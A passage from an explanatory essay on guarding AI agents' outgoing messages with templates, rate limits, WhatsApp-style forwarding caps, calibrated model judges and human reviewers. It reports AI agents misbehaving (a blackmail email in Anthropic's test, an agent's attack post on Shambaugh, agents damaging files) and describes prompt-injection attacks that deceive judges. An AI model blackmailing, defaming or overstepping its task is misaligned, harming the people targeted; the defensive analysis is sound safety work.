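People also fall back on free text when the list is inconvenient. ASECNA, an agency that runs air traffic services in much of western and central Africa, reported in *Reduction in the Use of Free-Text Messages* (2018) that controllers and pilots were sending many free texts, mainly because standard messages were missing or hard to find. Three control centres submitted the phrases they used most so that aviation authorities could consider making them standard. Accra's list included "UNABLE" and "ROGER", which the FAA's tables already contain as numbered messages. An office could similarly extend its templates by collecting the messages its agent most often had to leave to a person.

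Readers can still misunderstand a fixed wording. The FAA reports that after procedures changed in December 2024, the Gander control centre in Canada saw a significant increase in route messages that crews did not act on promptly or correctly. Data link also only supplements voice radio and is only for messages that aren't urgent, according to *CPDLC Free Text Messages* (2019), a paper from ATNS, South Africa's air traffic service. Aviation's use of data link is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do a whole job using only standard messages.

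### Judgment before the message exists

Templates move the semantic judgment to before any message is sent. Meta's reviewers have to decide whether a sentence threatens a customer, the same kind of decision a judge would make about an outgoing email, but they decide once per template and can take hours. The shield then only has to look up the template's name and check the typed values. If the invented office could do all its work with 100 templates, a person would review 100 texts instead of about 12,500 messages a year.

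However, a mistake at approval is repeated every time the agent uses the template, and the reviewer can't know the circumstances of each use. "Your payment is overdue" is a fair reminder to someone who owes money, but it is false if they have already paid. Approval therefore needs conditions that a program can check, such as an unpaid invoice in the accounts. A program can't check circumstances that aren't in any record. For example, a clinic may not have heard that a patient died last week, and a cheerful reminder about a check-up can hurt the family.

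Meta can partly correct for this by pausing or disabling a template after repeated negative feedback or if few people read it. The feedback comes from recipients, who know their own situation, but only after they have received the message.

### What the agent gives up

The office makes an exact shield possible by limiting the agent to templates with checked fields. The agent can't send the blackmail email, the post about Shambaugh, the invented testimony from the Zurich experiment or a recipe for a poison, because no approved text contains them. It can still misuse approved texts, for example by sending the same reminder fifty times, so the number of messages also needs a limit.

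An agent limited to approved templates also can't send most of the harmless messages that people want from it. If a supplier offers half an order this week and the rest in a month, the agent can accept or refuse, but it can't propose two-thirds now at a lower price unless somebody foresaw that offer. It can state a bill's total but can't explain to a confused customer why the bill is higher than last month's. The aviation standards even prohibit expressions of politeness as non-essential, which suits a cockpit but not a reply to a widow who asks a company to close her husband's account.

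For such cases, the office can approve one more text, "A colleague will call you today", and have the agent hand the conversation to a person. This works like HALT in Baheri and Wei's file-system shield. Meta's business agent also supports handovers to staff. How often the agent needs to hand over depends on the job. A clinic's reminders might fit into a few dozen templates. An agent that answers complaints would hand over most of its conversations, because customers usually complain about something the standard messages didn't cover.

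## Sorting by audience size and WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Approved templates prevent harm by removing free text. An office that wants to keep free text could instead limit how many people its agent's messages reach. WhatsApp can't read what its users forward, because it encrypts messages end to end, so it has tried such limits on a very large scale.

### From 256 chats to one

In 2018, rumours about child abductors spread on WhatsApp in India and led to a series of lynchings. The Indian government warned the company that it might sue, according to Fortune (2018). In July, WhatsApp (2018) announced a test of limits on forwarding, with a lower limit for India, and it tightened the limits several times afterwards:

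| Date | Most chats to which a user could forward a message at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 everywhere |
| April 2020 | 1 for "highly forwarded" messages |
| 2022 | 1 group for any message that somebody has already forwarded |

A message counts as highly forwarded once it has passed through at least five forwards. The message carries this count in encrypted form, so the company can't read the count either, according to WABetaInfo. Under the 2022 rule, a user can still reach a second group by selecting the message and forwarding it again, so mass forwarding takes more work but isn't forbidden.

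Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) reports that an earlier limit reduced total forwarding by 25%. Two weeks after the April 2020 change, the company announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Neither figure measures false messages. Meta acknowledges that people also forward helpful information, jokes and prayers, and the limits slow these too.

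WhatsApp's "highly forwarded" label groups harmful messages with ordinary ones. For *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) had a professional fact-checker classify about 2,000 items from Indian groups that carried the label. The fact-checker found 401 cases of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of propaganda, along with 1,149 ordinary items such as greetings, advertisements and local news.

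### Slower rumours and fewer rumours

A forwarding limit can delay a rumour without reducing the number of people who eventually read it. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups on networks of real public groups from Brazil, India and Indonesia. In their model, a user who receives a message in any group may share it with other groups, up to the limit, which exposes all their members to it.

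The lower limits slowed the spread by about tenfold according to the paper's results, and by up to a hundredfold according to its conclusion. But a message that people were keen to share still reached the whole connected network. In one version of the simulation for India, which used the timing of real posts, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes despite the limit of five.

Delaying a message can stop it if people lose interest before it spreads far. When Melo and colleagues gave messages a limited lifetime in their simulation, those that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and nearly everyone usually shared those that lasted 150. They suggest that someone could identify a false message earlier, at around round 50, and disable forwarding for it. That would require judging the content, which WhatsApp's limits were meant to avoid.

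The networks in the simulation are made up of public political groups, so the speeds may not apply to family chats. Measurements of real traffic under the limits also show messages travelling far. *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024), a conference abstract based on 760,000 messages, finds that the largest spreads came mainly from long chains of forwarding, which it attributes to the strict limits on forwarding to many chats at once. Using more than five million messages from 2023 and 2024, Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages travelled further along such chains and reached more groups than normal ones. They have no comparable data from before the limits, so the result doesn't show how much further harmful messages would have spread without the limits.

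*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of about 10 million messages from Brazilian political groups, found that users can also get around the limits easily. WhatsApp had marked some content as forwarded many times, but 59% of the duplicates of that content lacked the mark. Some of the 70% fall in marked messages may therefore reflect copies that the counter missed.

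There is a theoretical argument that limits improve what people read even if false messages survive. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, model a yes-or-no message that passes from person to person. If each person reverses it by mistake or on purpose with probability μ, the probability that it is still true after *t* steps is

(1 + (1 − 2μ)^*t*) / 2.

With μ = 10%, a message is true 90% of the time after one step but only about 55% of the time after ten, which is little better than a coin toss. A limit on recipients removes a larger share of the messages from far away than of those from nearby. If everybody hears from ten others and messages travel up to three steps, 10 of the 1,110 messages a person could receive (0.9%) come from one step away. Reducing the ten to five changes this to 5 of 155 (3.2%). The limit therefore raises the share of true messages,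 and nobody has to read the messages to apply it.

This argument depends on the original sources being mostly right and errors entering as people forward messages. It gives little reason to limit an agent's own messages, since a rumour the agent invents is false before anybody forwards it.

### Counting an agent's messages

A shield for an agent could limit the number of recipients per message, messages per day or public posts per day. Such rules suit a shield very well. For "no more than three public posts a day", the letters are "post", "midnight" and "other". The automaton has four safe states, for zero to three posts so far, and one violated state. Each post adds one to the count, and midnight resets it. The shield is exact for this rule and does not need the message body.

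Engineers already use counters like this. The guide *Restrict AI agent email recipients* from Nylas, a company that connects software to email accounts, suggests starting with limits of 50 emails an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. Its sample code records the times of recent emails and blocks another if 50 were sent in the last hour.

The Nylas code counts sends, so an email to 500 addresses uses up one of the 50. To limit recipients, the shield has to add up the addresses. *WhatsApp Broadcast Message Limit Per Day* (Kohen, 2026) describes a different limit for WhatsApp's business service, where Meta caps how many different customers a business can start conversations with in 24 hours. Enforcing that cap requires a record of which customers the business has already contacted, which is still easy to keep.

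If the invented office's 40 messages to unnamed strangers all went out within one hour, the Nylas limit of 50 would let them all through as long as the agent sent no more than ten others in that hour. A limit of ten would stop at least 30 of the 40. It would rarely block other messages, since the office's other 1,000 average about six per working hour. The recipient rule stops all 40, but an hourly limit needs no address book and would also stop a large burst of messages to known customers.

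The counter doesn't stop the office's other four harmful messages if the agent sends them in quiet hours. Once the count reaches ten, the shield blocks both injected messages and legitimate ones, such as a warning about a burst pipe, so an attacker can use up the limit to keep the agent from sending legitimate mail.

### Harm per reader

The idea behind these limits is a simple model of harm:

*H* = *h* × *n*

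Here *h* is the harm per reader, *n* is the number of readers and *H* is the total harm. If the shield keeps *n* at or below a limit *N*, *H* can't exceed *h* × *N*.

The model fits some false rumours. Suppose an agent falsely tells neighbourhood groups that the tap water is unsafe. Half of the readers believe it and each spend $4 on bottled water, so the average harm is $2 per reader. The rumour costs $4,000 if 2,000 people read it and $200 if a limit keeps it to 100 readers. The model works here because one reader's loss doesn't depend on who else reads the message.

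Sorting by audience size works less well for the rumours that led WhatsApp to limit forwarding. A hundred people who believe that a stranger abducts children may do nothing if they live in a hundred different towns, but may form a mob if they live in one village. A forwarding limit could prevent such harm entirely if it kept the number of believers in each place too low for a mob, but a count of total readers doesn't show where they live.

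A threat needs only one reader. The blackmail email in Anthropic's test went to one executive, so even *n* = 1, the lowest limit that lets an agent send anything, would have allowed it. More readers might have weakened the threat, because the executive would have had no reason to give in once the whole company had read about the affair.

A false accusation can do harm with only one reader besides the person accused, and some readers can do more harm than others. Suppose an agent falsely tells 1,000 people that a job applicant stole from her last company. One of them is the employer, who turns her down for a job worth $50,000. The other 999 are strangers whose lower opinions of her cost her $1 each, which brings the total to $50,999. If the agent may write to only one person and picks the employer, the limit prevents $999 of this harm, or about 2%. The correct formula for total harm adds up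 a separate amount for each reader, and limiting the number of readers doesn't limit the largest of these amounts.

With dangerous instructions, most readers do no harm, and the victims may never have seen the message. What matters is whether at least one reader is able and willing to use it. If each reader is such a person with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them is equals

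1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000. A post that 10,000 people read has a 9.5% chance of reaching such a person, while an email to 100 people has a 0.1% chance. A limit is therefore useful if an agent publishes a recipe for a poison by accident, but not if the reader asked for the recipe in order to poison somebody, because *n* is then 1 and *q* is close to 1.

### Readers who arrive later

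Even where the model fits, the shield needs the value of *n* when the agent sends the message. It can count the addresses in an email, but one address may stand for a mailing list with thousands of subscribers. A program can look up the office's own lists but usually not anyone else's.

WhatsApp's limits have the same weakness because they count chats rather than people. When the limit of five came in, a group could have 256 members. Meta's *Sharing Our Vision for Communities on WhatsApp* (2022) announced groups of up to 1,024. Five full groups of that size hold 5,120 people, as many as 20 full groups of 256 did under the old limit of 20. In November 2026 WhatsApp began raising the maximum to 1,500, according to Lacsina's *WhatsApp raises group chat limit to 1,500 members*.

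Forwarding adds readers who aren't listed in any address field. If the agent writes to *n* people and each reader brings in *r* new readers on average, the expected total is *n* / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. A message to 50 people reaches 100 if *r* is 0.5 and 500 if *r* is 0.9. The shield could allow for this by setting a lower limit if it had a good estimate of *r*, but *r* depends on how interesting the message is, which a counter can't measure.

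If *r* is above 1, the audience grows until there are no new people to reach or people lose interest. Cutting the first audience from 500 to 50 then mainly delays the rumour. If *r* is 2, the smaller audience grows to 500 within four rounds of forwarding. WhatsApp's limits can reduce *r* itself because they apply to everybody who forwards a message, while a shield around one agent limits only the first step.

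Public posts are even harder to sort by audience size, because they have no list of recipients, and search engines and news reports can bring readers for years. The agent's post attacking Shambaugh appeared on an obscure website, and much of its audience came later, through his replies and the press coverage. A limit of one public post a day would probably have allowed the attack and then blocked the apology that the agent published the same day.

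### Limiting a loss that has already begun

A limit that doesn't prevent the first harm can still keep a small accident from becoming a large one, provided each message does modest harm and somebody will notice the problem soon. Suppose a shop's agent starts emailing customers a wrong price, which the shop has to honour at a cost of $10 per customer. Without a limit, the agent could email all 20,000 customers in minutes and cost the shop $200,000. If it can send only 50 single-recipient emails an hour and staff notice after three hours, at most 150 customers get the email and the shop loses at most $1,500.

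The saving depends on someone using the extra time. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) describes WhatsApp's limits as having a similar purpose, giving the truth a chance to catch up. If nobody had checked the shop's outgoing mail, the agent would have reached all 20,000 customers in under 17 days.

The same calculation offers little reassurance for harms that are severe and hard to reverse. A limit of 50 emails an hour allows 50 blackmail emails an hour, and the first may be enough to ruin somebody. The limit can still reduce the number of victims, so it is worth adding to a shield that has some other way to catch threats, but it is a poor substitute for catching them.

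Limits also delay true warnings. If the shop discovers that a heater it sold can catch fire, an agent limited to 200 single-recipient emails a day needs 25 days to warn 5,000 buyers. The shop could let the agent exceed the limit for urgent safety notices, but an attacker could label an injected message as one, so somebody would have to read the message before lifting the limit.

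## Adding a judge of meaning and what 23 model judges could guarantee

Only a reader can catch some harmful messages, no matter how a shield uses recipients, channels and audience sizes. A shield can have a judge read the message and use the judge's answer to choose the letter, as with Ray's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients.

Suppose an office agent writes to a caterer who is not on the approved list, "Ms Okafor can't eat nuts." If the judge classifies an allergy as personal data, it assigns the email the letter "forbidden email" and the shield blocks it. Otherwise the judge assigns the letter "other" and the email goes out. The automaton works correctly in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge.

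### A guarantee that assumes correct answers

Ray's Theorem 1 assumes a fixed list of questions about meaning and a shield that always receives the right answers to them. Under these assumptions, a shield can be exact for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety rule that the shield's automaton can represent.

One half of the proof builds the shield by running the automaton and blocking every action that would lead to a violation. The other half starts from an exact shield, which never blocks anything in a history that obeys the rule and always blocks the first action that breaks it. The shield's mechanism therefore separates permitted histories from forbidden ones, which makes it an automaton for the rule.

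The automata in the theorem are somewhat stronger than finite automata because they can keep a separate total for each recipient. For example, they can enforce a daily limit on transfers to any one person without a judge. For the email rule, the theorem reduces the problem to one question about the email's body, but it gives no bound on how many forbidden emails get through when some of the judge's answers are wrong.

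### Misses and false blocks

A judge's miss rate is the share of harmful messages it passes, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks. A shield that relies on the judge is sound only if the miss rate is zero and permissive only if the false-block rate is zero.

Model judges usually give a score, say from 0 to 100, and the shield blocks everything at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that any method, including one that combines scores, can reach with the same information. An engineer who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs either more information or a judge that uses the existing information better.

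Even when the miss rate is small, the chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempts. If the miss rate is 5% and misses are independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one message through.

### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray had 23 language models rate how likely each of the same 132 short instructions was to violate a policy on safety, privacy, authorisation or similar matters. The instructions, 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, came from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested their recipient rules.

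A common summary of such scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. The AUC is .5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The 23 judges had AUCs from .660 to .858, and larger models were not consistently better.

The instructions are not emails, and the judges did not know who had written them, although authorship often determines whether an instruction is an attack. In a separate test, Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and all the text were identical, and swapped only the labels for what came from the user and what came from outside. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and scored the other 108 as ties. Information about the situation therefore helps a great deal, but only if the judge can use it.

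### Why a 5% target blocked everything

Ray turns scores into a guarantee by calibrating the threshold on known violations. With *n* violations and a target miss rate δ, the method computes (*n* + 1) × δ, rounds down to a whole number *k*, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the violations' scores. If *k* is zero, the only rule that meets the target is to block everything.

At a target of 5%, this happened to all 23 judges because there were too few examples. Ray calibrated on half of the items at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations. Even with 18, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, just below the 1 needed to set a threshold, so one more violation would have been enough.

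But they would probably not have made the shield much more useful, because the threshold would then have been the lowest score of any known violation, where the 10% target already put it. At that target, one judge, the open model Gemma-2-9B, missed 1.0% of violations and wrongly blocked 78% of harmless requests. In the invented office, a judge with these rates would block about 777 of the 996 harmless messages.

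A target of 1% requires at least 99 known violations, and a separate guarantee for each kind of harm requires at least 99 of that kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes the same problem for tool calls that contain credentials. For credentials alone, the lowest miss rate the researchers could have certified ranged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. They wanted 1%, so they pooled credentials with other high-risk fields and certified the group as a whole.

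In the invented office, four harmful messages a month remain after the recipient rule is applied. At that rate, collecting 19 would take almost five months, and collecting 99 would take more than two years. The collection would also mix threats with false accusations.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if future violations resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker who can alter what a judge reads can raise its miss rate, and calibrating on ordinary violations doesn't protect against this. Limiting the risk for a whole task is even harder. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-message task below 10%, the basic method divides the 10% equally among the messages. The resulting target of 0.5% per message takes 199 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division but requires a collection of comparable tasks.

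### Judges in live runs

Ray also put judges between a small language agent and its tools, and ran 949 AgentDojo episodes with injected instructions under each condition. With a 3-billion-parameter judge at a fixed threshold, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. The judge blocked 78% of all proposed tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

Much of this blocking prevented no attacks. In the simulated office with email and calendar, no attack succeeded even without the shield, yet the shield blocked 85% of calls there, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls overall, but successful attacks fell only to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

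Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In a rerun of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter shield, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that scores and logs from an unshielded agent can't, in general, show how well a shield will work. Two agents may behave identically until the shield blocks something, and then one stops while the other tries a new violation.

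A more recent test had much better results. *Jev-Guard* (2026) combined explicit rules about the scope of the task with a judge based on the model deepseek-flash. With this shield, the agent completed 57 of 64 normal AgentDojo tasks. On the 48 of 64 attacked tasks that the paper's checker covered, the shield let through no violations that the checker could detect.

### Stronger judges

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) calibrates judges that answer only "block" or "allow" and so have no threshold to adjust. It varies the judge's written instructions instead. A model drafts many versions, and a statistical test on held-out examples keeps those whose miss rate is below the target with 90% confidence. From these, the procedure picks the version that allows the largest number of harmless items.

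One of their tests resembles the email rule. The judge receives a list of protected items and decides whether an assistant's answer discloses any of them. The judge missed 52% of disclosures with unoptimised instructions. With instructions certified for a 30% target, it missed 15% and blocked only 3% of harmless answers.

A judge can also catch dangerous actions that fixed rules miss. In *AgentTrust* (2026), rules alone missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a set of 630. Adding a judge that intervened only when confident cut this to 0.9% without increasing false blocks.

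| Judge and test | Target for misses | Missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray: Gemma-2-9B, 132 instructions | 10% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Ray: 7-billion-parameter judge, 60 tool calls | 10% | 6.4% | 3% |
| Jawad and colleagues: gpt-5.4-mini, injections hidden in documents | 10% | 1% | 22% |
| Jawad and colleagues: gpt-5.4-mini, injections typed by users | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Jawad and colleagues: gpt-5.4-mini, disclosure of protected items | 30% | 15% | 3% |
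| *AgentTrust*: rules plus judge, 630 actions | none | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the judges, but they show that using a judge does not always mean blocking 78% of harmless items. Ray's own set of 60 tool calls was far easier to sort than the 132 bare instructions. None of these tests measures how well a judge recognises blackmail or a false accusation in an office email.

### Limiting what depends on the judge

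A designer can arrange the shield to limit the damage from a judge's wrong answer. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system in which a model writes a rule for each task before the agent reads any outside material. For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the rule lets the agent read that file and send one email to Alice's address. A judge then receives only the file and the draft, and answers whether the draft is a faithful summary.

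The judge can only add to what the rest of the rule forbids. If an attacker deceives it, a false summary may go to Alice, but nothing goes to anyone else. Tiffany and colleagues therefore evaluated security assuming that every judge gives the answer the attacker wants. Under that assumption, the rules excluded 93–95% of 949 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo. With the rules, the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 harmless tasks than without them.

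The protection was weaker on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, where the researchers wrote attacks that use the task's own tools and data. One attack changes a job candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The rules excluded 62–85% of these attacks, depending on the model. When the harm is in the text of a permitted document, protection may again depend on the judge.

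Judges also caused some of the lost tasks by reading requests too literally. One rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's software had stored it as a single payment.

### How many rules need a judge

Many of an organisation's rules don't concern meaning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the written requirements for three kinds of agent.

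| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 need only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments against a database, asking the user to confirm, or replacing the agent's words with a fixed template. But a simple check can still be wrong. In the airline tests of *Reason Less, Verify More*, only 5% of the calls one gate blocked were real violations.

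Hong and colleagues sort the other 33 requirements, or 26%, into four groups:

- Some concern tone or role. A medical assistant may have to stay neutral and avoid giving medical opinions.
- Some forbid made-up information. The customer-service agent may tell users only what they or its tools have supplied.
- Some prescribe a procedure, such as asking for a traveller's details before the details of the trip.
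- Some rely on common sense. The agent may not offer compensation unless the user "explicitly asks for it", and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

The procedural rules mostly need a different design, such as separate agents for each stage of a booking. The other three groups concern what a text means, and the ban on made-up information covers the same kind of error as a false claim in an email to a clinic.

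Rewording can make some of these rules checkable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can apply this rule directly, but the tools stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The 74% figure probably overstates how much code can do in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, while another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The three sets of requirements in the analysis were therefore unusually precise, and models had written the medical ones for the study. The figure also gives every rule equal weight, regardless of how much harm breaking it would cause, so it may understate the importance of rules that need a judge.

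### People as judges

An office can have a person approve the agent's messages, but that person could supply the answers Theorem 1 assumes only if they were always right. Recent measurements of people approving agents' actions are discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while a model judge blocked 89% of them. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

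Anthropic sells the product that contains this judge, and the testers were not risking their own files. They were also approving commands, which are harder to read than emails. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people look more closely at some kinds of request than others.

Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases in which agents damaged files. Approval was automatic in 80 of those cases, and the request showed a command without its effect on the files in 31. A request to approve an email at least shows the text that will be sent.

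*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people with no software background each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as spending money, sending information and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let about 40% of these seven through. Another group, who first wrote standing rules, let through 60%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then mostly approved what the agent asked for.

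More review can make a system less safe if it tires the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 decisions and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages don't describe real people. But the decline among Anthropic's testers makes the assumption plausible, and an attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

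The invented office sends about 50 messages a working day, so a person who approved all of them would soon reach the range where Anthropic's testers caught very little. Reviewing only messages to new recipients would be manageable, at about two a day, but the four harmful messages to colleagues, customers and the public would go out without review.

A model judge doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's earlier figures for its judge, which missed 17% of real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic. An email judge with the same error rates would stop three of the office's four remaining harmful messages in a typical month and block about four harmless ones. An office might well accept those errors, but the shield would be neither sound nor permissive.

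### Disagreement about what is harmful

Miss rates and false-block rates compare a judge's answers with labels assigned by people, who don't always agree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 requests and answers, and they agreed on 85.5%. A judge that matched one person's labels perfectly would still be wrong on about one in seven items by the other's labels.

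Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for people who sorted prompts into safe and harmful. The researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong model had misclassified, so agreement on ordinary messages should be higher.

Using models to assign the labels doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of model annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples.

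People agree much more when the question is precise. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people used a written rubric to decide whether models' answers to harmful requests were unsafe, and they agreed on 182 of 183 answers. In Yan's study, three annotators agreed closely on whether a tool handles sensitive data or affects other people, with a kappa of 0.89.

Without a stated rule, even a single benchmark can contradict itself. Hong and colleagues describe one in which an agent must refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but must answer almost the same question elsewhere.

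An office can therefore get more consistent labels by writing more precise rules. The rule "Never send health information to anyone outside the company" would settle how to label the email about Ms Okafor's allergy, but it would also keep the caterer from learning that she can't eat nuts. The office could add an exception for information that the recipient needs, but the judge would then have to decide what a caterer needs to know.
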